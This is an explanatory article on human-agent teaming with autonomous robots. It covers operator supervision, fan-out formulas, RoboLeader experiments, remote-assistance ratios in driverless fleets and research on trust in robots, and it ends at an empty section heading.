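# Human-agent teaming with autonomous robots: trust, differences between operators, and decision authority

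## What does a person do in a team with autonomous robots?

In human-agent teaming, people share a task with software that plans or acts on their behalf, sometimes by controlling robots. Researchers study it as part of human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that deals with how people work with machines. Much of the evidence on robots comes from simulator experiments, including a long series from the US Army Research Laboratory.

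In one of those simulators, a person sits at a screen with a street map and a small video picture from each of several ground robots. The robots drive along ready-made routes while the person searches the video for armed insurgents and roadside bombs, among friendly soldiers and civilians who make the search harder. The robots cannot recognise targets, so the person has to click on the small pictures to enlarge them. When a robot meets an obstacle, or an intelligence message marks part of the area as hostile, a planning program called RoboLeader works out which routes run through the closed area. It draws a detour that stays close to the area's edge and rejoins the old route, then sends it to the screen, where the person accepts or changes it. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of this set-up with 30 people from the Orlando area.

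The person at the screen is the operator, who supervises or steers one or more robots. An agent is software that plans or acts toward a goal on the operator's behalf, with or without a robot body. RoboLeader is an agent without a body, and it works between the operator and the robots, which drive and carry the cameras. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, add that an agent must be able to monitor its surroundings and generate courses of action. They also warn that "autonomy" is misleading in military settings, because the agent stays subordinate to its human supervisor, much as a soldier does to a commander.

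The operator in this scene exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals for machines, watching them and stepping in, instead of steering them continuously. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) uses Thomas Sheridan's list of five supervisory roles. The supervisor plans before the automation starts, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome for next time. In the RoboLeader sessions, the routes were already planned, so operators mostly monitored and intervened.

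Operators need situation awareness, which Mica Endsley's standard 1995 definition divides into three levels. These are perception of what is happening around the robots, comprehension of what it means and projection of what is likely to come next. For example, an operator might see a truck across the road in one robot's video (perception), realise that it blocks that robot's route (comprehension) and foresee that the detour will leave some streets unsearched (projection). Chen and her colleagues measured situation awareness by blanking the screen five times in each half-hour session and asking questions such as which robot was closest to a given area.

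Workload is the mental demand of the task. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which operators rate the task's mental, physical and time demands and their own effort, frustration and performance. In the version that the RoboLeader team used, operators also compared these six items in pairs to set each item's weight in the total score. The score measures how hard the work felt, so an operator can report a low workload and still miss a lot.

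Level of autonomy is how much of a task the machine does without the operator. A widely used scale has ten levels, from fully manual work to a computer that acts without human input. It makes more sense to assign a level to each task than to the whole machine. The RoboLeader system, for example, did most of the route planning but none of the target detection.

### Steering, supervising and teaming

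An operator can also steer a robot by hand, which researchers call teleoperation. *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming* (Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, 2008) summarises a five-year programme but leaves out the sample sizes. It describes experiments in which participants played a gunner who had to spot threats near their own vehicle, and most of them also had charge of a robot somewhere else. They spotted fewer nearby threats as the robot task grew from watching the robot, to sending it from waypoint to waypoint, to steering it. But they found more targets through the robot's camera when they steered than when the robot drove itself. Barnes and his colleagues infer that steering pulled attention toward the robot and away from the gunner's own surroundings. Supervising the robot frees some of that attention, but the operator may then look less closely at the robot's camera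 feed.

Working with a machine as a teammate is supposed to involve more than supervising it. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain the difference with the example of a pilot. The pilot trusts an autopilot with his life and thinks of it as part of the controls, but he would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of his human wingman. He can easily check the autopilot, whose job is rigid and predictable, but he would have to hand over control to the drone and trust it to help when he needs it. They derive five requirements for teaming from this contrast and from research on human teams. The machine needs agency, the capability and authority to act by itself, and it must communicate. Its human partner must understand its intent. The two must share mental models, that is, have matching pictures of the task and of each other's strengths,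 and each must depend on the other's work. RoboLeader would fail the agency requirement because the operator has to approve its route changes.

### Is "teammate" the right word?

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a National Academies expert committee, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own roles and responsibilities. A machine can meet that definition without being human or resembling one, and the committee prefers to compare AI teammates to working animals. A team can still have a commander, and the committee holds that the human should generally have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons. Treating people and AI as a team lets researchers draw on more than three decades of research on how teams communicate and coordinate. The committee nevertheless thinks it misleading to give AI systems human-like features.

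Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to calling robots "teammates". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that he wants designers to replace the imagery of autonomous teammates with that of "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices", or supertools. In his view, the word "teammate" suggests that agency lies partly with the machine, and once people think of agency as shared, it becomes unclear who answers for a mistake. With a tool, everybody knows that the user is in control. He also argues that the metaphor encourages designers to imitate human sociability when they should be making the machine predictable.

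Since both camps want a human in authority, their dispute is about how the word "teammate" affects people, which can partly be tested. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 505 students read about an AI joining their team, described as either a "tool" or a "teammate". Those who read "teammate" credited the AI with more agency and more capacity for feeling, and students who saw more agency in it also found it more useful and more inviting to work with. When the analysis controlled for perceived agency and feeling, though, the "teammate" label itself made the AI seem less useful and harder to deal with. The students did not work with a real system, and the experiment did not measure whom they would hold responsible for an error, which is Shneiderman's main worry.

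A second problem with the word "team", and a more important one for anyone using the research, is that it covers several arrangements, and a finding from one may not apply to another. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads, who talks to whom and how long the team lasts, and identified five kinds of team. One paper has a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building, while another has two people and an AI flying a photographic reconnaissance mission. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of this literature concerns what Hughes and Habli label an assistant, in which one person and one AI take turns, with the person in command and always acting first. Their search for the phrase "human-AI team" would have missed a lot of robot research, where "human-agent"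 and "human-robot" are more common, but their point applies there too. They also note that teams typically last longer than a single encounter. The people in the RoboLeader experiment had about an hour of training and an hour of missions, so they formed only a first impression of the agent.

People may also see such machines differently now. In 2010 Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini wrote that people treated unmanned systems as sophisticated equipment, not as team members. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, grant that AI lacks consciousness and human-like intentions, but think it now influences decisions enough to reopen the question of what a team member is.

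A group of ten researchers argued in November 2026 that "tool or teammate" combines three separate questions. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a news article from RC Trust, the German research centre where two of them work, describes all three. The first is functional and concerns what a system does. The second is how people experience it, for instance whether they trust its advice or treat it as a colleague. The third is normative and concerns what role the system should be allowed to have and who remains accountable. A system might do a colleague's work and feel like a colleague, yet be unable to carry a colleague's legal or ethical responsibility. The argument is conceptual and brings no new data, but it clears up much of the disagreement. The National Academies committee is mostly discussing function, while Shneiderman is mostly discussing how a word chosen to describe function comes to imply responsibility.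 If these questions are kept separate, researchers can study human-agent teams, and call them that, without conceding anything about who is accountable for a wrong route.

### From the cockpit to the ground robot

Many of the field's concepts come from aviation, where automation turned pilots into supervisors decades before anyone supervised several robots. In a 2001 study cited by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, pilots noticed an unexpected change in their automation's mode in only one of 32 cases.

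Ground robots added new difficulties. Unlike a pilot, who sits inside the machine, a robot's operator sees a distant street through a camera and often has another job to do at the same time. The Army's five-year programme on soldiers and robots studied these conditions and had produced nearly a hundred papers by 2008, when Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues summarised it. The first RoboLeader experiment followed in 2009.

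*Human–Agent Teaming for Multirobot Control* (Chen and Barnes, 2014) reviews the efficient supervision of several robots, appropriate trust, situation awareness, differences between individual operators, and the retention of human decision authority, meaning the right and the practical ability to make or overrule a decision. These topics are connected. One person can supervise many robots only if the robots do more by themselves. The more they do, the more the operator's trust matters, because it affects how often the operator checks them. Trust here means the attitude that a robot will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. An operator who stops checking loses situation awareness, and with it the practical ability to overrule a decision, even if the right to do so remains. Operators also differ from one another, and Chen and Barnes single out spatial ability, attentional control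 (the ability to focus, resist distraction and switch between tasks) and experience with video games.

### How to read the experiments

Most of the evidence on these matters comes from small experiments, and a few statistical terms are necessary to judge them.

A comparison between people gives each condition to a different group. In the RoboLeader experiment, some operators had the agent and others did not. This design is weaker because one group may happen to contain more capable people. A comparison within people puts everyone through all the conditions. Each operator in the experiment ran one mission with four robots and one with eight. Comparing operators with themselves removes much of the noise, but practice or fatigue can carry over from the first mission to the second, so the experimenters varied the order.

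Operators without the agent rated their workload 5.3 points higher than operators with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same operators rated their workload 4.9 points higher with eight robots than with four, and that difference was significant, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the number of robots had no effect. The smaller gap was significant because it came from comparing each operator's ratings in both conditions, while the larger one came from comparing two small groups. Finding no significant difference between two small groups is therefore weak evidence that there is no difference.

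To study a trait such as spatial ability, researchers often use a median split: they divide participants at the median test score and compare the "high" half with the "low" half. This is easy to picture but discards information. It treats people just above and just below the cut as different kinds of operator, though they may be nearly identical, and it ignores the difference between an average scorer and an outstanding one. Chen and her colleagues avoided this in the main RoboLeader analysis by using each participant's actual score.

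An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another. In one experiment in the 2008 summary, participants used an aid that pointed out possible targets and was right 60% of the time. Some had a false-alarm-prone aid, whose errors were mostly needless alerts, and others had a miss-prone aid, whose errors were mostly failures to report real targets. Participants who rated their own attentional control highly did better with the miss-prone aid, while those who rated it low did better with the false-alarm-prone one. These opposite effects cancelled out, so the averages alone showed no difference between the two kinds of aid.

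Small samples also cause the most trouble when researchers test for interactions. If a study splits thirty people into two groups of fifteen, then divides each group by whether its members had the agent, each cell has only seven or eight people. One or two unusual participants can then create or hide a crossover interaction.

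## How many robots can one person supervise?

While a robot works by itself, its operator can attend to another one. The number of robots that one person can supervise therefore depends on how long each robot can go without attention and how much attention it then needs. Olsen and Goodrich turned this idea into a simple formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns away from it. To measure it, researchers have to choose a performance measure and set its lowest acceptable value. Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a robot that drives in whatever compass direction the operator sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. If performance is how fast the robot approaches its destination, its neglect time ends when it stops. Denser woods shorten the neglect time and better obstacle avoidance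 lengthens it. Driving more slowly also lengthens it, so a long neglect time is not worth much by itself.

Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get a robot working acceptably again. The operator has to choose which robot to help, find out what has happened to it, decide what it should do and translate that decision into commands. Moving a mouse or joystick takes up little of this time.

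### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can run effectively. Each robot goes through a cycle in which it works alone for its neglect time and then occupies the operator for its interaction time. It therefore takes up a share of the operator's time equal to the interaction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. If the robots are all alike, dividing one by that share gives the number that fit:

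fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the robot that the operator is helping while the others work alone. Suppose each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. While one robot works alone, the operator can help four others for 15 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs help again. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or 5 robots.

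This only works if the robots need help one at a time and at even intervals. If two need help at once, one has to wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds waiting time to interaction time. If each robot in the example waits 10 seconds, the fan-out drops to 60 ÷ (15 + 10) + 1, or 3.4.

The extra term is better understood as a penalty for the time that robots spend doing poor work or none. A waiting robot doesn't use any of the operator's time, so 3.4 is not the number of interactions that fit into a cycle. Cummings and Mitchell present their version as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person can handle.

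### What the formula leaves out

Robots wait mainly because several need help at once and have to queue, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on bombing missions. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, an easier one with seven events that called for a new plan and a harder one with thirteen. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of the total delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, and queues accounted for much less. The total includes the time operators spent solving problems.

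When the researchers put the harder session's waiting times into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision aid. The most automated aid armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, and predicted capacity still fell by 36%. Another aid highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is uncertain.

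Switching between robots also takes effort. An operator who turns to a new robot sees its camera view but has to remember or look up what is beside and behind the robot. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this effort limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. A computer could choose the next robot, but the operator might then take longer to understand the situation because they wouldn't know why the computer chose that one.

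The formula also requires robots that work independently. If two robots are pushing a box together, neither can continue while the other waits for help, so their separate neglect times are of little use in the formula. The task can also limit how many robots are useful. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing, even if the operator has attention to spare.

Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze, and had eight minutes to get the objects and robots out. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, while teams of six and eight left more robots behind than smaller teams did. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how much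 losing a robot mattered.

Interaction times hardly changed with team size, but neglect times grew a lot. People with only a few robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened the time the robots spent working alone. As a result, the original formula predicted a larger fan-out when the measurements came from teams with more robots. Adding waiting times made the predictions steadier but too low. None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently predicted the best team size. Fan-out is still useful for comparing two designs or estimating a rough upper limit on robots per person, but it isn't reliable enough for deciding how many people to put on a shift.

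Operators also have good reason to stay below the ceiling. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance suffered once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example with 60 and 15 seconds, a 70% limit would allow only three robots, even if none of them ever had to wait. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing robots and also found signs that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

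### Four robots or eight: the first RoboLeader experiment

RoboLeader was an attempt to reduce the attention that each robot needs. It plans a route one street junction at a time, always choosing the neighbouring junction closest to the destination in a straight line. Other parts of the program set the start and end of each stretch of route. When a place suddenly needs searching, they plan one stretch to that place and another from there to the robot's original destination. If a robot breaks down, they plan a route for the recovery team. RoboLeader also suggests unsearched areas for robots that finish early.

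In the 2010 experiment, Chen and colleagues decided at random which of the 30 participants worked with the agent. Each mission, whether with four robots or eight, contained ten insurgents and ten bombs, and six events that forced a change of route: three obstacles and three intelligence messages. People without the agent had to notice each event and redraw the route themselves. The average results were as follows:

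| | No agent, 4 robots | No agent, 8 robots | RoboLeader, 4 robots | RoboLeader, 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found (of 10) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found (of 10) | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.4 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 67.1 |

When the number of robots doubled, operators found about 12 of the 20 targets instead of 15, and their awareness scores fell by almost half, with or without RoboLeader. People with higher spatial ability found more targets, as in other Army experiments. RoboLeader had no significant effect on targets found, awareness or workload, but its users finished about 13% sooner, in an average of 20.68 minutes instead of 23.77.

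Chen and colleagues did not test why operators found fewer targets with more robots, though they cite earlier studies in which operators lost awareness as they switched between more and more robots. The way the task worked suggests a more specific reason. The robots could follow their routes for minutes without help, so their neglect time for driving was long. But they couldn't recognise targets, so a robot was only searching while the operator watched its video. Neglect time for searching was therefore close to zero, and an operator with eight robots had to divide their attention among eight small pictures.

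This would also explain why RoboLeader saved time without helping people find more. It took over the re-routing, which came up only six times in a mission, and left all the searching to the operators. In a follow-up published in 2011 with 28 people, Chen and colleagues had the agent help with the task they were scoring, by working out how four ground robots should surround a moving truck. People trapped the truck 63% of the time by themselves and 89% of the time with the agent's help.

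In the 2010 experiment, RoboLeader's users also clicked on fewer of the video thumbnails, and the gap was widest with eight robots. Chen and colleagues interpret this as complacency, but other explanations are possible. RoboLeader's users had shorter missions, which left them less time to click. People without the agent may also have opened some videos to find out which robot was stuck, something RoboLeader's users could learn from its suggested detours. The number of clicks did not correlate significantly with the number of targets found.

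### What newer interfaces change

If operators lose track of their robots because the information is scattered over many small windows, it might help to put most of it in one picture. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional model of the site that shows the drones, their routes and the finished walls. The operator can zoom in on a drone to fly it by hand or redraw its route while the other drones continue by themselves. A small flat map and a status list supplement the model.

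Six experienced drone pilots used the system to supervise simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. Their awareness of the drones' condition, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Their awareness of the mission's overall progress fell less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and 0.70. Workload rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and 6.3 on a ten-point scale. With five drones the pilots tried to improve the routes, while with fifteen they mostly left the drones alone until an alert came up.

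Output per drone hardly changed between five and ten drones (39.6 and 38.2 inspection points) but fell to 32.1 with fifteen. Xu and colleagues link this drop to the pilots working more reactively. But at that rate, fifteen drones cover about 480 of the site's 532 points, so some drones may have had too few points left to inspect, which is the task limit that Olsen and Goodrich described.

In tr
ial runs before the study, each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. Following Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, Xu and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get a fan-out of 10.6. No "plus one" is needed because the 263 seconds run from one call for help to the next and already include the interaction. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper limit, since radio delays and real danger would make interactions longer, and regard five to ten drones as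 the practical range. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for real flights.

The study had no comparison group with an ordinary screen, so we can't tell whether the miniature model raised the number of drones a person can handle. Much of the other recent work on headsets has a different aim. According to Xu and colleagues, IGUANA and SafeSpect, two 2025 systems, are mainly for flying a single drone by hand. For much larger fleets, several of the FleetScape pilots wanted more planning before take-off, and two suggested commanding drones in groups, for example one group per building. There is little evidence at that scale, and in *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on 'Many-Agent' Control Applications*, Miller, Adams and colleagues (2021) described human control of 50 or more machines in the real world as understudied, even as many organisations were rushing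 to deploy them.

### Ratios in real fleets

The clearest published ratio comes from driverless taxis. Waymo had about 70 people on duty as remote assistance agents at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for roughly 43 vehicles, several times more than anyone managed well in the experiments.

But these people respond to the cars' requests for information rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. They therefore don't supervise 43 cars in the way that a RoboLeader operator supervised eight robots. The ratio does give some indication of how rarely the cars need help. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and the staff were always busy, each car could get an average of only about 84 seconds of someone's time per hour. If some cars were parked, the others could get more.

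How many robots one person can supervise also depends on what a robot does while it waits for an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If that works as described, a slow answer delays a delivery. A soldier who is slow to look at a robot's video may miss a bomb, so a robot-to-operator ratio that suits trucks or taxis is no guide for a military search.

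Other companies are less open than Waymo. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, for their internal policies on remote assistance, such as operator-to-vehicle ratios. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro did not give a ratio. Aurora described its policies in general terms, and May Mobility called the information confidential. According to the Human Progress commentary *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, regulators in China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

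Even a published ratio does not show how hard the staff work or how long vehicles wait. Both depend on how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes, the same two quantities used to calculate fan-out. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in.

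## How does an operator come to trust a robot?

How long an operator leaves a robot alone depends on the operator's trust in it as well as on the robot's neglect time. An operator who trusts a robot a great deal may ignore it for long stretches and then struggle to catch up with what it has been doing, while one who distrusts it keeps checking it and neglects other work.

Soldiers have gone to both extremes in trusting robots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts, the American medal for troops wounded or killed in action. Another robot, SWORD, went to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they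 did not trust it to behave safely in a dangerous situation.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude about how helpful an agent will be when a person is both uncertain and vulnerable. A person is vulnerable when they have something to lose, as soldiers do when they enter a street that a robot has just searched. Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, so an operator may trust a robot and still check it when ordered to. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when complexity or an unexpected event prevents them from fully understanding it.

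McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, quote another common definition, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Willingness is closer to action than an attitude is. An operator who thinks well of RoboLeader's detours may still be unwilling to accept one unchecked when it runs close to a hostile area. That operator trusts the agent by Lee and See's definition but perhaps not by this one.

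Lee and See name three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) summarises these as what the system does, how it operates and why its designers made it. An operator who has seen RoboLeader produce five good detours can base trust on performance. An operator who knows that it always picks the neighbouring junction closest to the destination can base trust on process, and can foresee that it might head into a dead end. An operator who knows that its designers built it to reroute robots and not to find bombs can base trust on purpose. A track record takes time to build, but an instructor can explain process and purpose before the first mission.

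Trust in robots can also be social. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed robot experiments from 2018 and 2019 and distinguished performance-based from relation-based trust. According to *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, performance-based trust concerns a robot's reliability and competence at a task, while relation-based trust means accepting it as a social agent. The operator of a route planner mostly needs performance-based trust. A robot that keeps an older person company needs more relation-based trust, so findings about companion robots may not apply to military ones.

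Operators also bring some trust or distrust with them. Another review, *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), drew on 127 studies and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as being on a quiet training ground or under fire, and on the operator's current state. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that learned trust has an initial part, which people form before they use the system, and a dynamic part, which they form while using it.

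Initial trust can determine whether anyone uses a robot. Hancock and colleagues know of several occasions when military robots never came "out of the box", often because they had a bad reputation or looked complicated. In an emergency, initial trust may be the only kind that operators have time to form. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) discusses the "swift trust" that firefighters need to work with an unfamiliar robot. Firefighters may base this trust on a certificate, the robot's appearance or their earlier dealings with the organisation that supplied it.

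### Which factors matter most

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. For theirs, Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies of trust in robots, published between 1996 and 2010. Ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental comparisons. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things have no linear relationship. The effect size for experiments, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread.

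Robot factors had the largest effects on trust (r = 0.24, d = 0.67). The environment, which includes the team and the task, came next (r = 0.11, d = 0.47). Human factors such as personality and experience had almost no effect (r = 0.09, d = −0.02). The robot's performance correlated with trust at 0.34, while attributes such as its personality and human likeness correlated at only 0.03.

However, the evidence on human factors was very thin. The experimental figure came from two studies, one with an effect near zero and one with a large negative effect. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant. Several of the studies they included concerned robots for the home or for older people. They also excluded studies of decision aids that did not involve a robot, so it is unclear how far their results apply to a planning agent such as RoboLeader.

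Hancock and other colleagues published an updated meta-analysis in 2021 that covered many more studies. The table compares its correlations, as Kalluri reports them, with those from 2011. The number of studies is in brackets.

| Factor | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.60 (66) |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.45 (24) |
| Human factors | 0.09 (7) | ability 0.27 (12), characteristics 0.22 (19) |
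| Environment | 0.11 (4) | team 0.27 (8), task 0.17 (13) |

Kalluri gives the total for 2021 as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The rows add up to 142, so the higher figure may count each study once for every factor it examined.

Robot performance remained the strongest factor, but human factors now had a significant effect too. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) lists personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots among these, and adds performance expectancy (how well people expect the robot to perform) and satisfaction with the interaction. Satisfaction is a doubtful cause of trust, because people who already trust a robot are probably more satisfied with it, and a correlation cannot show which came first.

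The early evidence on robot attributes was mixed, so the increase from 0.03 to 0.45 is less of a reversal than it looks. Besides the correlation of 0.03, the 2011 analysis included experiments that gave attributes an effect of d = 0.47, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23 if the groups are of equal size.

McKenna and colleagues searched for studies from January 2011 to June 2020 and sorted them by what made people vulnerable: relying on a robot of unknown competence, giving it personal information, risking money in a game, or standing near a large, heavy machine. Studies of the robot's competence were the most likely to show increases in trust, but the analysis relating the four situations to one another was not significant. The review therefore gives some evidence that performance builds trust, but weaker evidence that it does so more than anything else.

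Performance's large effect on trust helps designers, because they can make a robot more reliable but can't change its operator's personality. The 2021 results give employers a reason to consider differences in trust when choosing operators.

### Measuring trust

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) divides measures of trust into questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals. In one widely used questionnaire, the checklist by Jian and colleagues, people rate 12 statements about a system on a seven-point scale. Some statements express confidence, such as that the system is dependable, and others suspicion, such as that it is deceptive. Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale is specific to robots, and its short version has 14 items, which makes it practical to repeat during a session.

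Questionnaires are cheap, but people can interpret the same item differently. Webb and Hunt cite a 2021 study by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, who found that people define some of the words differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. For example, asking whether a robot is "sincere" might make sense to someone who thinks of it as a companion but not to someone who thinks of it as a vehicle. Giving people clear definitions and instructions beforehand can reduce this problem. Also, in the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled in 2011, researchers had almost always asked about trust only once, after the interaction, so the answers show little about how trust had developed.

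Behavioural measures include whether people delegate a task to the robot, how quickly they respond to it and how soon they step in. Webb and Hunt also describe their work on movement synchronisation, which is how closely a person and a robot move in time with each other. A robot could estimate this during a mission without interrupting anyone. Physiological measures include heart rate, the skin's electrical activity, brain activity and eye movements. They can be recorded continuously, but they are hard to interpret. For example, a person's pupils may widen because of distrust, but they also widen with mental effort.

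These measures can disagree even when all of them work properly. A questionnaire measures an attitude, whereas behaviour also depends on the stakes, the workload and the alternatives. An operator with eight robots may accept every detour the agent suggests because they have no time to check them, and afterwards give the agent a low trust rating.

Sometimes the link between attitude and behaviour disappears. Lyons and colleagues cite a study in which a planning program proposed new routes for a drone. When participants could see the reasons for a proposal, they complied twice as often, and compliance no longer correlated with trust. Perhaps they could now judge each proposal on its merits instead of relying on their general opinion of the planner. Measuring only compliance could have given the false impression that trust had doubled.

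### How trust changes with experience

People's trust in a robot changes as they see it succeed and fail. In Bayesian models of trust, a person starts with an expectation and revises it after each event. Kalluri mentions a 2024 model by Guo and colleagues that covers teams of several people and several robots and includes both direct and indirect experience of a robot.

A minimal version for one operator and one robot needs only two numbers. Let a be the operator's accumulated good experience with the robot and b the accumulated bad experience. Trust is the good share of the total:

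trust = a ÷ (a + b)

This is the average of a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If an operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2, trust is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. Training and reputation also contribute to these starting values, so they needn't represent ten real events. If the robot then fails and the operator gives this failure three times the weight of a success, b rises to 5 and trust drops to 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62. Three successes with a weight of 1 each then raise a to 11, but trust recovers only to 11 ÷ 16, or 0.69. It takes twelve successes in a row after the failure to get back to 0.80.

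Trust would recover slowly even if the operator gave failures no extra weight. Starting from 0.80, one failure would lower trust to 0.73, while one success would raise it only to 0.82. Someone who already expects the robot to succeed learns little from another success. So trust falling faster than it rises doesn't prove that people weigh failures more heavily.

The total amount of experience also affects how much trust changes. An operator with a = 80 and b = 20 also starts at 0.80, but the same failure reduces trust only to 0.78. This agrees with a finding, cited by Kalluri, that people with long experience of robots change their trust less after a single outcome.

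Giving failures extra weight also makes an operator underestimate a robot's reliability in the long run. If a robot succeeds nine times out of ten and each failure counts three times as much as a success, trust settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. With equal weights it would settle at 0.90, the robot's real success rate. This caution may be sensible where failures have very serious consequences, but an accurate forecast requires counting successes and failures equally.

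The model leaves out a lot. It treats a robot that got lost in thick smoke the same as one that got lost on a clear road, and a failure an hour ago the same as one just now.

### A simulated team

Kalluri built a more elaborate model, an agent-based simulation, in which a program gives each simulated individual simple rules and calculates what happens as they interact. No real operators took part. The simulated people had numerical values for trust, expertise and stress, and they worked on tasks alongside simulated robots that varied in reliability, warmth and how often they communicated.

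Kalluri compared the simulation's results with eight benchmark correlations from the 2021 meta-analysis. The simulation's correlations fell within the benchmarks' 95% confidence intervals for four factors: reliability, transparency, communication and people's general propensity to trust. It underestimated the effects of warmth, expertise and tenure (time spent working with robots), and overestimated the effect of collaboration. Tenure's correlation with trust was 0.06, against a benchmark of 0.22. The simulation ranked the factors in roughly the same order as the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set the rates at which trust rises and falls, so even the four matches are not an independent test.

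A bigger discrepancy is in the ratio of trust lost to trust gained, which averaged 0.31 in the simulation, compared with a benchmark of 1.50 that Kalluri takes from the 2021 meta-analysis. Kalluri attributes the low ratio to relatively scarce failures and many opportunities for trust to recover. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio was still only 0.53 when the robots were just 30% reliable. Other parts of the model, such as the robots' frequent communication, probably raised trust whether or not the work went well.

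In other scenarios Kalluri ran, teams with unreliable robots had the highest trust (73 out of 100) but completed only 33% of tasks, while teams with very reliable robots had the lowest trust (38) and the highest success rate (64%). Kalluri concludes that trust and performance can diverge. But the teams with unreliable robots started with a trust level of 70 and the others with 20, so the gap was there from the beginning. The simulation is useful for generating hypotheses about calibration, but it did not reproduce the effects of expertise and tenure, so it is a poor guide to how real operators differ.

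### Can a robot repair trust?

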